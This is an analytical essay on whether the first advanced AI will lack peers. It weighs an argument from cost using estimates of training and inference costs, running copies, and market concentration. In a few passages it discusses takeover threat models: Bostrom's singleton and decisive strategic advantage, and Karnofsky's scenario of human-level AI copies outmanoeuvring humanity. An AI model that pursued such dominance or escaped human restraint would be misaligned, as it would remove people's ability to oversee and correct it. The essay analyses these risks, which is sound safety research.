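# Will the first advanced AI be the only one? Cost, dominance, and protecting people until there are many

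## The argument that the first advanced AI will be the only one

The first advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the first system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Researchers who worry about such systems have long asked how many there will be. If several arrive at about the same time under different owners, each may limit what the others can do, roughly as rival states and companies do now. If only one arrives, only people and weaker machines can limit what it does.

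A familiar reason to expect only one advanced AI is that the first might improve too quickly for anyone to catch up. It might do this through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the AI that does the next round of improvement. A simpler reason is that the first advanced AI may cost so much that only one can exist for a while. The argument from cost has five premises.

1. The builder of the first advanced AI will be working at the limit of what the richest project can afford.
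2. So nobody else can build one at that time.
3. The builder cannot run a second one either.
4. This state of affairs lasts long enough to matter.
5. While it lasts, no comparable AI can restrain the first, as the members of a later population of AI systems might restrain one another.

If all five premises are true, people need protection designed for that period, because they cannot count on AI systems to keep each other in check. The later population in the fifth premise is an AI ecology, meaning a lasting population of different AI systems with comparable power, none able to overrule the rest. Whether an AI ecology would protect anyone depends on conditions that the argument leaves open.

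The argument's lone AI is a dominant system, meaning one that no other AI or coalition can match for the time being. The five premises don't imply that this dominance is permanent, and they don't assume that the AI is hostile. A well-made system and a badly made one would equally lack peers, but the lack of peers to restrain it would matter far more to people if the system were badly made.

### The cost of building and the cost of running

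"What the richest project can afford" could refer to either of two bills, and the difference turns out to matter a good deal.

A modern AI model is a large network of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights during training. Developers show the network an enormous quantity of text, images or other examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, the algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) describe a first stage of training that takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, followed by stages that refine the model for particular uses. They estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

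Training produces a file of learned numbers called the model weights. To use the model, someone loads the file onto chips and gives the model a task, and the chips compute an answer from the weights. This computation, called inference, happens every time the model does anything.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, treats training as a fixed cost, which the developer pays once per model, and inference as a variable cost, paid at each use. Like a recipe, the weights are what economists call non-rival, meaning that one person's use of them leaves no less for others. A developer can therefore load the same weights onto more chips without training the model again. The running instances, or copies, start out identical and can work on different tasks at the same time. Each copy needs chips and electricity, so the available hardware limits how many an owner can run.

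Developers can also shift some of the cost between training and inference. A model that spends longer on a problem, by working through intermediate steps or by producing many candidate answers and picking the best, can match a larger model that answers quickly. In *GATE*, ten to a hundred times more inference has the same effect as about ten times more training. Beyond a few factors of ten, more inference can't make up for a model that is too small for the task. The owners of two equally capable advanced AIs could therefore afford to run vastly different numbers of copies.

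High training costs or high inference costs can keep rivals out, but only high inference costs stop the builder from running a second copy. A project could spend all its money on training and then find that copies are cheap to run. Cost can therefore support both the second and third premises only if the first advanced AI is expensive to run as well as to build.

### Four meanings of "only one"

Someone who says there will be only one advanced AI may be counting running copies, trained models, owners or final decision-makers, and these counts can easily differ.

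Whether the first advanced AI is "the only one" depends on what we count. Suppose that one company trains a single advanced model and runs a million copies of it. There is then one trained model with one owner, but there are a million running AIs. There are also many final decision-makers, because the company still answers to courts and regulators and cannot overrule foreign governments.

The last of the four counts has its own literature. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) borrowed the set-theory term for a set with exactly one member to describe a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton if nothing else could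 threaten it or thwart its plans. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could also be one. Bostrom also allowed for a singleton with no central office, in which a moral code with rewards for followers and penalties for everyone else spreads until the whole world acts on it. He added that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain many different independent agents pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. A singleton is therefore compatible with any number of AI systems.

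| Case | Running copies | Trained models | Owners | Final decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only advanced AI runs on one machine, in a world of independent states | One | One | One | Many |
| One company runs a million copies of one model | A million | One | One | Many |
| Thousands of organisations each run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download | Many | One | Many | Many |
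| One company runs several separately trained models | Many | Several | One | Many |
| Citizens of a world republic own many different AI systems | Many | Many | Many | One |

Of the four counts, the count of models is the least clear-cut. *GATE* notes that developers keep adjusting models after release and sometimes deploy an early version while training continues. If a company trains one copy of a model further for legal work and another copy for chemistry, a strict count gives two models, though they share most of what they learned. Counting owners can instead give too low a number, because a product that looks like a single AI may contain several models. Bengio and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which combines models of different sizes and capabilities behind one chat window.

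The argument from cost uses different ones of these meanings in different premises. Its second premise rules out another builder, and so another model with another owner, while its third rules out another copy. Its fifth concerns a comparable AI that could act as a restraint. It is far from obvious that a second copy of the same model could do this, since it would have the same weights, and so any aims or faults that came from training.

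If copies of one model do not restrain one another, the conclusion would hold even if the third premise were false, because a million copies under one owner would leave everyone else at least as exposed as one copy would. If copies do restrain one another, much depends on whether the builder can afford a second. Showing that the first advanced AI will be cheap to copy is therefore not enough to refute the argument, because whether it holds also depends on how the copies would act toward one another.

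### Where the argument comes from

No founding text appears to set out all five premises. The premises are spread across different texts from several decades, usually in support of some other conclusion.

In *The Scientist Speculates*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) gave an early account of what the first intelligent machine might cost. He supposed that engineers might first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard and then, "at many times the expense", one with that of a human baby. For a small percentage more, they could match the baby Newton. People could educate this machine, explain to it how it was built, and have it work on a successor that would be bigger but far cheaper for its size. Good expected explosive scientific progress from that point. The first machine's high price matters in his sketch mainly because the machine itself would bring the price down.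 He drew no conclusion from the price about how many machines there would be.

Bostrom's "singleton" came to be the usual term for a world with one AI in charge. His argument is about control, though readers can easily take it for a version of the argument from cost. In his account, an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use its superiority to stop others from catching up, even if they could pay for a system of their own. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* added the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to allow complete world domination. In the argument from cost, rivals lack a system only because they can't yet afford one, and nobody has to stop them.

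The closest early statement of the first and third premises is Anders Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). It summarises a talk that he and Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had given the day before, on 6 October, at a European conference on computing and philosophy in Munich. Sandberg wrote that anyone who thinks hardware is what limits AI should assume that the first system will be "pretty close to the limits" of its makers' budget, running on a future equivalent of the largest supercomputers or of Google's servers. Little computing power would be left for more copies.

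Sandberg contrasted this with the case in which software is the obstacle. Hardware then keeps improving for years while researchers look for the right ideas. When they find them, there is a hardware overhang, meaning more computing power than one copy needs, so the builder can run many copies at once or run one very fast.

Sandberg thought that without spare hardware, machine intelligence would at first grow only as fast as people could add computing power, which would give society some warning. He worried much more about the overhang case, in which spare hardware already exists, because a sudden breakthrough would leave little time to make the AIs safe and would tempt whoever moved first to cut corners. The argument from cost starts from the same shortage of hardware but concerns a different danger, that an AI without copies or rivals has no equal to hold it back. The two views are compatible,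 since a shortage of computing power could both slow events down and leave the first system without peers.

The talk also contained a reason to doubt that hardware would be the constraint. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), the conference paper, begins from a then common forecast that processing power beyond that of the human brain would be cheap within a few decades and that the software for human-level AI would follow within two decades after that, so human-level AI would arrive before 2060. Sandberg's summary described the link between better hardware and better AI as fairly weak in many fields, though real. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without any comparable gain in machine intelligence. A few months later Anna Salamon, also of the Singularity Institute, similarly suggested that by the time somebody designs the software,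 there may be enough hardware to run AIs at far more than human speed, and that software can be copied (Salamon, 2011).

*Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a discussion of Bostrom's book on the forum LessWrong, offers an economic reason for the first premise, that the first builder will be near its spending limit. A commenter there considered an AI project that reaches human level on very little hardware and could then cheaply buy much more. The commenter thought this would be somewhat surprising, since cheap, useful hardware can partly substitute for good software, and a sensible project would already have bought a lot of it. This argument supports heavy spending better than it supports spending to the limit, because a project also stops buying when the next chip adds too little.

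### How later evidence bears on the premises

The cost of development bears on the first two premises. Most organisations cannot afford the hundreds of millions of dollars that present systems cost, and the first advanced AI could cost much more. Whether anyone else can build one depends on both the price and how far the second-richest project trails the richest. Followers may also be able to build one more cheaply than from scratch through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation cannot by itself advance the state of the art, since it needs an existing teacher, but that it can speed up the spread of advanced capabilities, even from models whose weights are secret.

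Most of the newer evidence concerns the third premise, that the builder cannot run a second copy. Running one copy of a trained model takes "perhaps only a few dozen chips", according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), while training takes tens of thousands or more. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) notes that the developer can use the training chips for inference once training ends, and cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that they could then run millions of copies. Forethought likewise expects, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that developers could run automated AI researchers in very large numbers soon after AI can do AI research.

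Ord also gives the best modern reason for taking the third premise seriously. If developers reach new levels of ability by using a hundred times more inference on each task, the same chips can handle only one per cent as many tasks at once. The first human-level systems might at first cost more to run than the people they could replace.

The fourth premise, about duration, depends on how quickly developers can run more copies and how quickly the cost of building a system falls. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the improvement in inference efficiency at around tenfold a year and the growth in computing power for inference at two and a half times a year or more. Together these would let developers run about 25 times as many copies of equal ability after twelve months. At that pace, a builder who could run exactly one copy in January could run two before the end of March,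 provided that the trends held and all the growth went into copies. Ord, drawing on the research group Epoch AI, gives a decline of about fourfold a year in the cost of training a model at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. This decline affects the lead, which is the time a follower needs to match what the leading system can do now. The first builder may be able to run a second copy long before anyone else can build a comparable system.

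Evidence on the fifth premise is indirect, because nobody has yet observed advanced AI systems restraining one another. The closest discussion in the early literature is Bostrom's account of what limits the damage when a single state goes bad. Better-run states may overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants, their technology may spread across the border, and their example may encourage reformers at home. Bostrom argued that a bad singleton would face none of these checks. A dominant AI system would fall short of a singleton, because states, companies and weaker AI systems would still exist alongside it. It is harder to say how much they could do against a system more capable than any of them.

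## The cost of running: one copy or many

The third of the five premises in the argument from cost is that the builder of the first advanced AI cannot run a second copy. This premise is the easiest to quantify. It is false if the builder's chips can run two copies, and most published estimates put the number they could run in the tens of thousands or higher.

### Short of hardware or short of ideas

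Shulman and Sandberg distinguish two cases. If hardware is holding AI back, the first copy takes up nearly all of its builder's computing power. If software is holding it back, there is a hardware overhang, meaning more computing power than one copy needs, by the time somebody writes the software, and many copies can start on the same day.

In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg argued that the search for software is likely to be slow because hard ideas tend to come one after another. Researchers must wait for the result of one experiment before they can plan the next, so ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand people working for ten. Money therefore buys chips faster than ideas, and hardware gets ahead of software. Sandberg also noted that spare chips could run a larger and more capable AI instead of more copies. An owner who chose a larger or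 faster AI could end up with only one, even if software had been the obstacle.

Both cases compare the builder's hardware with the hardware an AI needs to run. A modern developer reaches its hardware limit earlier, during training, which takes far more computing power than running does. So even a developer limited by hardware can have an overhang, because the chips it used for training can run a great many copies once training ends.

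The third premise would be on firmer ground if the first advanced AI were a brain emulation, meaning a detailed computer simulation of a particular human brain. Sandberg thought that hardware might be the limit there. Whoever builds an emulation scans a brain instead of training a network, and so has no need of a huge stock of training chips. The first emulation could plausibly fill the largest machine available. (If neuroscience turned out to be the obstacle instead, Sandberg pointed out, emulations would have an overhang too.)

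### Dividing the training chips among copies

For a trained model, the number of copies comes from one division:

copies = available computing rate ÷ computing rate per copy

Suppose, for illustration, that training uses 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The builder's chips then perform about 5.8 × 10^19 operations a second. Suppose also that the finished model has a trillion active parameters, the weights that take part in producing each piece of output. Language models write in tokens, which are chunks of text averaging about three quarters of a word, and each token takes about two operations per active parameter. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second therefore needs 2 × 10^12 × 50 = 10^14 operations a second. Dividing the chips' rate by the rate each copy needs shows that the same chips could run about 580,000 copies at once.

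Each of those copies would also process text about six times as fast as a person thinks, based on Epoch AI's estimate that human thought runs at about 380 words a minute, or a little over eight tokens a second.

The example makes two simplifications, and both raise the count. The first is to assume that a chip does as much useful arithmetic when running a model as when training one. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about the automation of AI research, assumes that training gets 40 per cent of a chip's theoretical speed. Epoch AI assumes between 5 and 30 per cent for running a model. At 5 per cent, the count falls eightfold, to about 72,000.

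The example also ignores memory. To write each token, the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory, along with the copy's record of the text it has handled so far. The weights are the same for every copy, so one fetch can serve hundreds of copies. Dean considers a hypothetical 2027 inference chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model with ten trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes. After a small allowance for other uses, 11 terabytes remain for the copies' records, enough for 440 copies that each keep track of 20,000 tokens. A thousand such chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. To make each copy faster, the owner can spread the model over groups of ten chips and run only ten copies on each group, which gives 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each.

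On these figures, each copy's record takes up a fortieth of a terabyte, against 5 terabytes for the weights, so a machine that already fetches the weights for one copy has to move only about half a per cent more data to serve two. If each copy must keep track of a million tokens of text, the records grow fiftyfold and a chip has room for eight copies instead of 440. An AI that works on one project for weeks might need a record that long, so memory limits could make the total number of copies much lower than the simple division suggests.

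A builder would have room to run only one copy if it had trained the model on very little text. Making the model bigger would not reduce the number of copies. In an appendix, Ord approximates the compute for the main stage of training as parameters multiplied by training tokens, and the compute for running the model as parameters multiplied by the tokens it writes. Small constants aside, a bigger model raises both by the same proportion. Chips that trained a model on ten trillion tokens, Ord's round figure for a model at the level of GPT-4, can generate roughly ten trillion tokens in the same time. One copy at 50 tokens a second writes about 430 million tokens in 100 days. If training took 100 days, a limit of one copy would require training on roughly that many tokens, which is more than twenty thousand times less than Ord's figure.

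People learn to think from far less text than today's models do. A training method as efficient as a child's learning would bring the cost of training much closer to the cost of running, and would lead to the scarce-hardware scenario that Shulman and Sandberg described. Current methods are nowhere near that efficient.

Spending much more computation on each piece of work also reduces how much work the chips can do. If each piece takes 100 times more computation, the chips in the example can do only as much as 5,800 of the original copies could.

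| Change to the example | Copies, or the equivalent in work done |
|---|---|
| None | 580,000 |
| Chips are an eighth as productive in inference as in training | 72,000 |
| Each unit of work takes 100 times more computation | 5,800 |
| Each unit of work takes 10,000 times more computation | 58 |
| 10,000 times more computation, and chips an eighth as productive | 7 |

A factor of 10,000 has a rough precedent. Ord reports that OpenAI demonstrated o3 using 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Even at that factor, the builder in the example could run seven copies. Reducing seven to one would take a further loss of capacity, perhaps because of memory limits or because the builder has promised chips to other uses. So the third premise could hold, but only if several things went badly for the builder at the same time.

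### What the published estimates count

Published estimates run from under ten thousand copies to the trillions, partly because their authors count different things.

In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky concluded that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He based this on an earlier report's estimates of the computation needed to train and run such a system. His method divides the total training computation by what one copy uses in a year, so the result does not depend on the number of chips or their speed. Applied to the example above, this method gives about 160,000 copies. The remaining gap, a factor of a thousand or more, comes from the earlier report's assumption about how much more computation it takes to train such a system than to run it.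 Karnofsky was also writing before reasoning models, which can use large amounts of computation on a single answer.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says his figure of millions of copies fits the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. He adds that each copy could work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so millions of copies could do the work of a much larger number of people.

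In October 2025 Epoch AI tried to count workers instead of copies for an existing system, GPT-5. It estimated, from OpenAI's stock of inference chips and separately from ChatGPT's traffic, that GPT-5 was producing around 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's output was equivalent to about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needs more tokens than a person does for the same job. It typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks from the evaluation organisation METR that take a person about an hour. At that rate OpenAI had the equivalent of between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The figure covers only tasks that GPT-5 can do, which leaves out much of what people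 do at work.

Epoch AI also tried a method that earlier writers had favoured, which divides the available computing rate by a guess at the human brain's. Assuming 10^15 operations a second for the brain, it estimated that OpenAI's chips were equivalent to only about 100,000 workers. Much of the spread in published estimates comes from assumptions like these, because nobody knows how many operations a second a brain performs, or whether the first advanced AI will need more or fewer.

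The token counts are more useful here than the headline figure because they show how much inference a real system used. By Epoch AI's figures, a person thinks about 30,000 tokens an hour. GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many to do work that takes a person an hour. The 580,000 copies in the example write about 2.5 trillion tokens a day, and at GPT-5's rate of use they would do the work of 300,000 to 3 million people.

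A developer needs chips for training and experiments as well as for running copies. Epoch AI estimated that about 44 per cent of OpenAI's computing power went to inference. Dean's forecast, written in April 2025, covers the AI researchers that a developer would run for its own use. It has the leading company running 300,000 copies in early 2027 and 600,000 by the end of that year on just 6 per cent of its computing power. (His summary gives about a million for the end of 2027, which doesn't match his detailed table.) Dean keeps the share low because researchers need chips for their experiments, and beyond a certain point extra researchers would have nothing to test their ideas on. He acknowledges that the numbers depend on the scenario's very rapid progress. But the reasoning about experiments would apply to any developer that wants better AI more than it wants extra staff, and such a developer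 might run far fewer copies than it could.

### When the AI has to think for longer

All of these estimates would be lower if the first advanced AI reached its level by thinking at great length. Ord, who made this case in February 2025, argued that this also affects how suddenly advanced AI would arrive. If the first human-level system costs less to run than the people it can replace, its owner can put it to work at a profit, spend the profit on chips, run more copies and repeat. But each tenfold increase in inference may raise the running cost by up to ten times, and eventually the system costs more than human labour. The loop then doesn't start, so researchers would have time to study the system, and governments could watch demonstrations of it, before it changed society.

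This argument supports expecting few copies, but not only one. An owner that loses money on every copy can still run several thousand if it has the chips and a reason to, such as research or other work it doesn't plan to sell. The owner can also adjust inference to the task, unlike training. Ord gives the example of spending 1,000 times more on a hard mathematical problem than on one that can be solved by intuition. A builder with capacity for only one copy at full effort could therefore run a thousand at ordinary effort, which is enough for many jobs. Ord also mentions that higher running costs might leave more room for small firms, which matters more for the second premise than for this one.

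In October the research organisation GovAI published a revised version, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, which hedges several of the claims and moves the assumed plateau in training from the level of GPT-4 to that of GPT-5. In a footnote, Ord writes that it might be better to think of heavy inference as making the AIs slower rather than fewer. If each answer takes a chain of reasoning 100 times as long, all 580,000 copies in the example keep running, but each takes 100 times as long to finish. Copies that would have worked at 10 to 100 times human speed might then be slower than people. The amount of work done in a day is the same on either description, but the choice matters a great deal for the third premise, because if the AIs are slower rather than fewer, the builder still has more than half a million of them.

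Developers can also use inference compute to run many attempts in parallel and have the system select the best one. A commenter on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a January 2025 forum post, observed that running a huge number of copies side by side is also a way to scale up inference. An AI that needs 100 parallel attempts to produce one good answer could count as a single AI or as a team of 100.

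The post started from the price of o3, which at its highest setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle on ARC-AGI, a test of visual reasoning. It argued that if the first human-level systems were that expensive, Karnofsky's scenario, in which a swarm of human-level AIs outmanoeuvres humanity, would be much less plausible.

The writer Gwern replied that developers would not leave the system so expensive. In his view, the main use of a costly reasoning model is to produce training data for its successor. When the model finds a correct solution after a long search, the developer can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on what remains, so that it reaches the answer more directly. The cost of running the system falls from 1,000 times the normal amount to 100 times, then to ten, and eventually to the normal amount or less. Gwern added that a developer has little reason to sell the expensive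 version while it can keep training successors, so outsiders might see only the cheap one.

Ord had his own version of this counter-case, based on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The program's network suggested promising moves, and a search procedure used them to look many moves ahead, which made the play stronger but took much more computation. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the network and search would choose together, and repeated the cycle over 29 million games. By the end, the network with search reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, while the best human players are in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Training therefore gave the network much of the ability that had previously required search, though the most superhuman play still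 needed it.

A game of Go has a winner, so the program can use the result to judge whether its thinking was good. Several commenters doubted that the method would work as well where answers are hard to check. Answers in mathematics and programming are often easy to check, but those in politics or history mostly aren't. An advanced AI, by definition, does most kinds of intellectual work, so it may stay expensive to run for some kinds long after it has become cheap for others.

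This style of training raises another difficulty for the third premise. A developer that trains a model on the results of the model's own long searches must first run many of those searches, mostly in parallel. By the time it has an advanced AI, it will have been running many copies of slightly weaker versions for months. Being able to run only one copy of the finished system would be an abrupt change. Another commenter similarly argued that a leading laboratory could at any time move its chips from development to inference, and would then have a large number of very fast AIs. Only a laboratory or a major government could afford to do this, but those were the actors that worried the commenter.

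### The falling price of a given ability

The cost of solving ARC-AGI puzzles has fallen nearly 6,000-fold since late 2024, when o3 scored 88 per cent at about $3,000 a task. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, has since verified a score of 98 per cent on the same version for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 a task. Expecting the same drop everywhere would be rash, because ARC-AGI is a famous test that developers have had every reason to work on. The starting price was also unusually high, since the o3 run was a demonstration at the most expensive setting.

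Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the trend more broadly. They calculated the price of running each model on a whole test by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest available price per token, so their figures include the extra tokens that reasoning models need. The data cover science questions, competition mathematics and software engineering from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best performance for the money, the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers contributed to this fall, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms.

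They also found that the price of running the most capable models rose by a factor of between three and 18 a year, as developers made models larger and had them reason for longer. On the science questions, about half of the progress over time was associated with higher spending on inference.

The first advanced AI will be the most capable model on its first day, so the rising price at the frontier is the better guide to how many copies its builder can run at the start. After that, the relevant price is that of a fixed level of ability, which has been falling. Ord's worry about cost concerns the start, and so far frontier models have cost much less to run than a person would be paid for the same work. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do for $1 to $10 a piece of debugging that takes a software engineer an hour, for which the engineer might earn $50 to $100. If frontier prices kept rising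 at the faster end of the range while abilities grew slowly, that gap could close in a couple of years.

Later evidence on the fall in prices is less encouraging. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched about 21,000 posted prices to a scale of ability built from test scores, and estimated that the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a wide margin of error. The estimated price didn't fall at all from January to July 2026. Nearly all of the earlier fall came from new models that offered more ability at similar prices, since sellers rarely cut the prices of existing ones.

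Zhu's result differs from that of Gundlach and colleagues partly because they measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score, while Zhu tracked the whole range of models on sale, including many that few careful buyers would choose. The studies also cover different periods. The difference in method doesn't explain the whole gap, since even the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than earlier studies had found. Zhu can't tell whether the price of a finished task, which matters most for an AI that thinks at length, fell or rose. The token counts behind that part of the study come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman used in another 2026 study, which estimated that the cost of a task fell about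 thirteenfold a year. Zhu says the data cannot test that estimate.

Suppose a builder began with only enough chips to run one copy at full effort, and could buy no more. Competition would not lower its costs, because nobody else would be selling a comparable system, but better algorithms could. At the threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the same chips could run a second copy after seven or eight months. At Zhu's slower rate for tokens, it would take about 16 months if the number of tokens per task stayed the same. New chips would shorten either wait. The builder might instead use the freed capacity to run a single, more capable AI. Developers have often made that choice with their best models, which is one reason the price at the frontier has kept rising.

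## The cost of building: one developer or several

A company that runs half a million copies of one model still owns the only advanced AI in the world if nobody else can train one. It follows from the first two premises that nobody else can, because the first builder will be spending as much as the richest project can afford.

High costs could keep other developers out in three ways. Others might not have the money. They might have it but expect to lose it, because the market repays only one developer. Or one buyer might take so much of the supply of chips, electricity or skilled staff that nobody else can get enough. The argument from cost, as stated, relies on the first possibility, which has the least evidence.

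### Whether anyone else has the money

Cottier, Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most computation-heavy models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI wrote in its summary that, if this growth continued, the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford. Chips and other hardware made up about half to two thirds of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4. Research staff made up most of the rest, and energy made up 2 to 6 per cent.

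The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, is that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, costs multiply by 43 over three years, compared with 14 at the lower rate of 2.4-fold a year. Better chips offset only part of the increase, because the computation used in training has grown fivefold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year.

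The final training run is also a small part of what a developer spends on research. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. The first developer to build advanced AI has to pay for failed experiments as well as successful ones, but a later developer that knows what worked might skip many of these experiments.

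If followers can skip experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research spending. Denain and Wu checked this in the accounts of two smaller Chinese companies. At MiniMax the share was about 23 per cent, more than twice OpenAI's, but at Z.ai it was only 12 per cent. They call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right, since it covers only three companies and the estimates have wide margins of error.

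These costs are large, but so are the sums that several developers can now raise. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected in June that the largest cloud and internet companies would make capital investments of $770 billion this year and over $1 trillion in 2027. That money pays for data centres with many users, so it isn't any one developer's training budget, but developers can rent the data centres' computing power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its spending in 2025.

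Cost would leave only one developer if the richest project could afford to build advanced AI and the second-richest could not. At least two developers are spending tens of billions of dollars a year, so the cost would have to be far higher than it is today. A training run that costs $1 billion in 2027 would cost about $525 billion in 2032 if costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year. Perhaps only one project could afford that, or none. Cost could therefore leave a single developer in the 2030s if nobody builds advanced AI sooner and budgets don't keep up.

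Epoch AI found in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. But in an August case study of Anthropic, it concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing power.

### Whether the market repays more than one

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Natural monopolies tend to arise where a product is expensive to develop but cheap to supply to each extra customer, as trained AI models are.

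Suppose a sole seller of advanced AI would earn 100, after paying to run the model but before paying to develop it. A second seller would force prices down, so each would earn 35. If development costs 50, the first firm makes a profit of 50 and a second would lose 15, so the second stays out even if it has the money. If development costs 30, two firms would each make a profit of 5, so both can enter.

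| Development cost | Size of the market | Profit of a sole seller | Profit of each of two sellers | Firms that can make a profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Original | 70 | 5 | Two |
| 50 | Original | 50 | −15 | One |
| 50 | Doubled | 150 | 20 | Two |
| 110 | Original | −10 | −75 | None |

The number of developers depends on the size of the market and how hard firms compete, as well as on development cost. If a market is just large enough for one firm to recover that cost, a market twice the size can support two. But two firms with nearly identical systems may keep undercutting each other until prices barely cover the cost of running the models. Neither then earns anything towards development, so even if developing a system costs little, only one firm can be profitable.

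In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek applied this reasoning to large general-purpose AI models. They argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, because training costs are high, running costs are low, and computing power, data and skilled staff are scarce. They noted that a single producer would be most efficient, since several firms would otherwise each pay to train large models for the same tasks. They expected intense competition only among less advanced models. At the time, OpenAI had a clear lead with GPT-4.

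GPT-4's lead did not last. In the revised version of *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) reported that 16 developers had produced models better than the original GPT-4. The best four models came from different companies, and users comparing answers from the first and fourth would prefer the first's only about 58 per cent of the time. Prices barely covered running costs. One of the four companies, Elon Musk's xAI, had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

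Korinek and Vipra thought monopoly was still possible. As development costs rise, a market of a given size supports fewer firms, but better models also enlarge the market, and they thought it unclear whether costs or the market would grow faster. Many internet platforms competed fiercely and lost heavily for years before one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits, and the same could happen with AI. They thought the growing cost of competing had already helped push three smaller developers into deals that were sales in practice, though not formally.

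So far the market appears to have grown fast enough to support more than one developer. Anthropic had strong competitors throughout 2026, yet it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of about $17 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Without a one-off charge of $2 billion, the third quarter would also have shown an operating profit. A developer without a monopoly was therefore roughly covering its costs, including research. One analyst expects the profits to be temporary, and the company's spending commitments rise steeply from here.

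### Why some would enter at a loss

The entry example assumes that every developer wants to make money from selling AI. A government may want its own system so that it doesn't depend on a foreign company for defence or public services. If that independence is worth 20 to the government, a second system that earns 35 from customers is worth 55 to it in total. This is more than the development cost of 50, so the government will build the system even though the market can repay only one commercial firm. States already spend heavily to secure their own chip supplies. Korinek and Vipra list more than $50 billion from the United States, €43 billion from the European Union and a Chinese fund of $47.5 billion.

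Companies can also have reasons to fund AI development that loses money. Meta gave away its Llama models because it makes its money from advertising and was too far behind to charge for them. A cloud company that invests in a developer may get some of the money back when the developer rents the cloud company's computers. Other investors may accept years of losses in the hope of owning the firm that survives.

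A second developer can also enter the market by mistake and then stay. If it has spent 50 on a model that will earn only 35, closing won't recover the 50, so it does better to keep selling as long as customers pay more than the model costs to run. Two firms can therefore share a market for years, even though the second would not have entered had it known what it would earn.

### When running costs more than training

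Ord points out that the pressure towards a few large firms depends on which costs are growing. A firm with many customers can spread the cost of training over all of them, but it has to pay for inference separately for each. He argues that if the next hundredfold increase in computing goes into inference, the advantage of size shrinks and smaller firms may find it easier to compete.

Suppose training costs $1 billion, and one firm has ten million customers while another has one million. If it costs $10 to serve each customer, the large firm's total cost is $110 a customer and the small firm's is $1,010, so the small firm can't compete. If serving a customer costs $1,000 instead, the totals are $1,100 and $2,000. The small firm is still at a disadvantage, but a specialised product might now make up for it.

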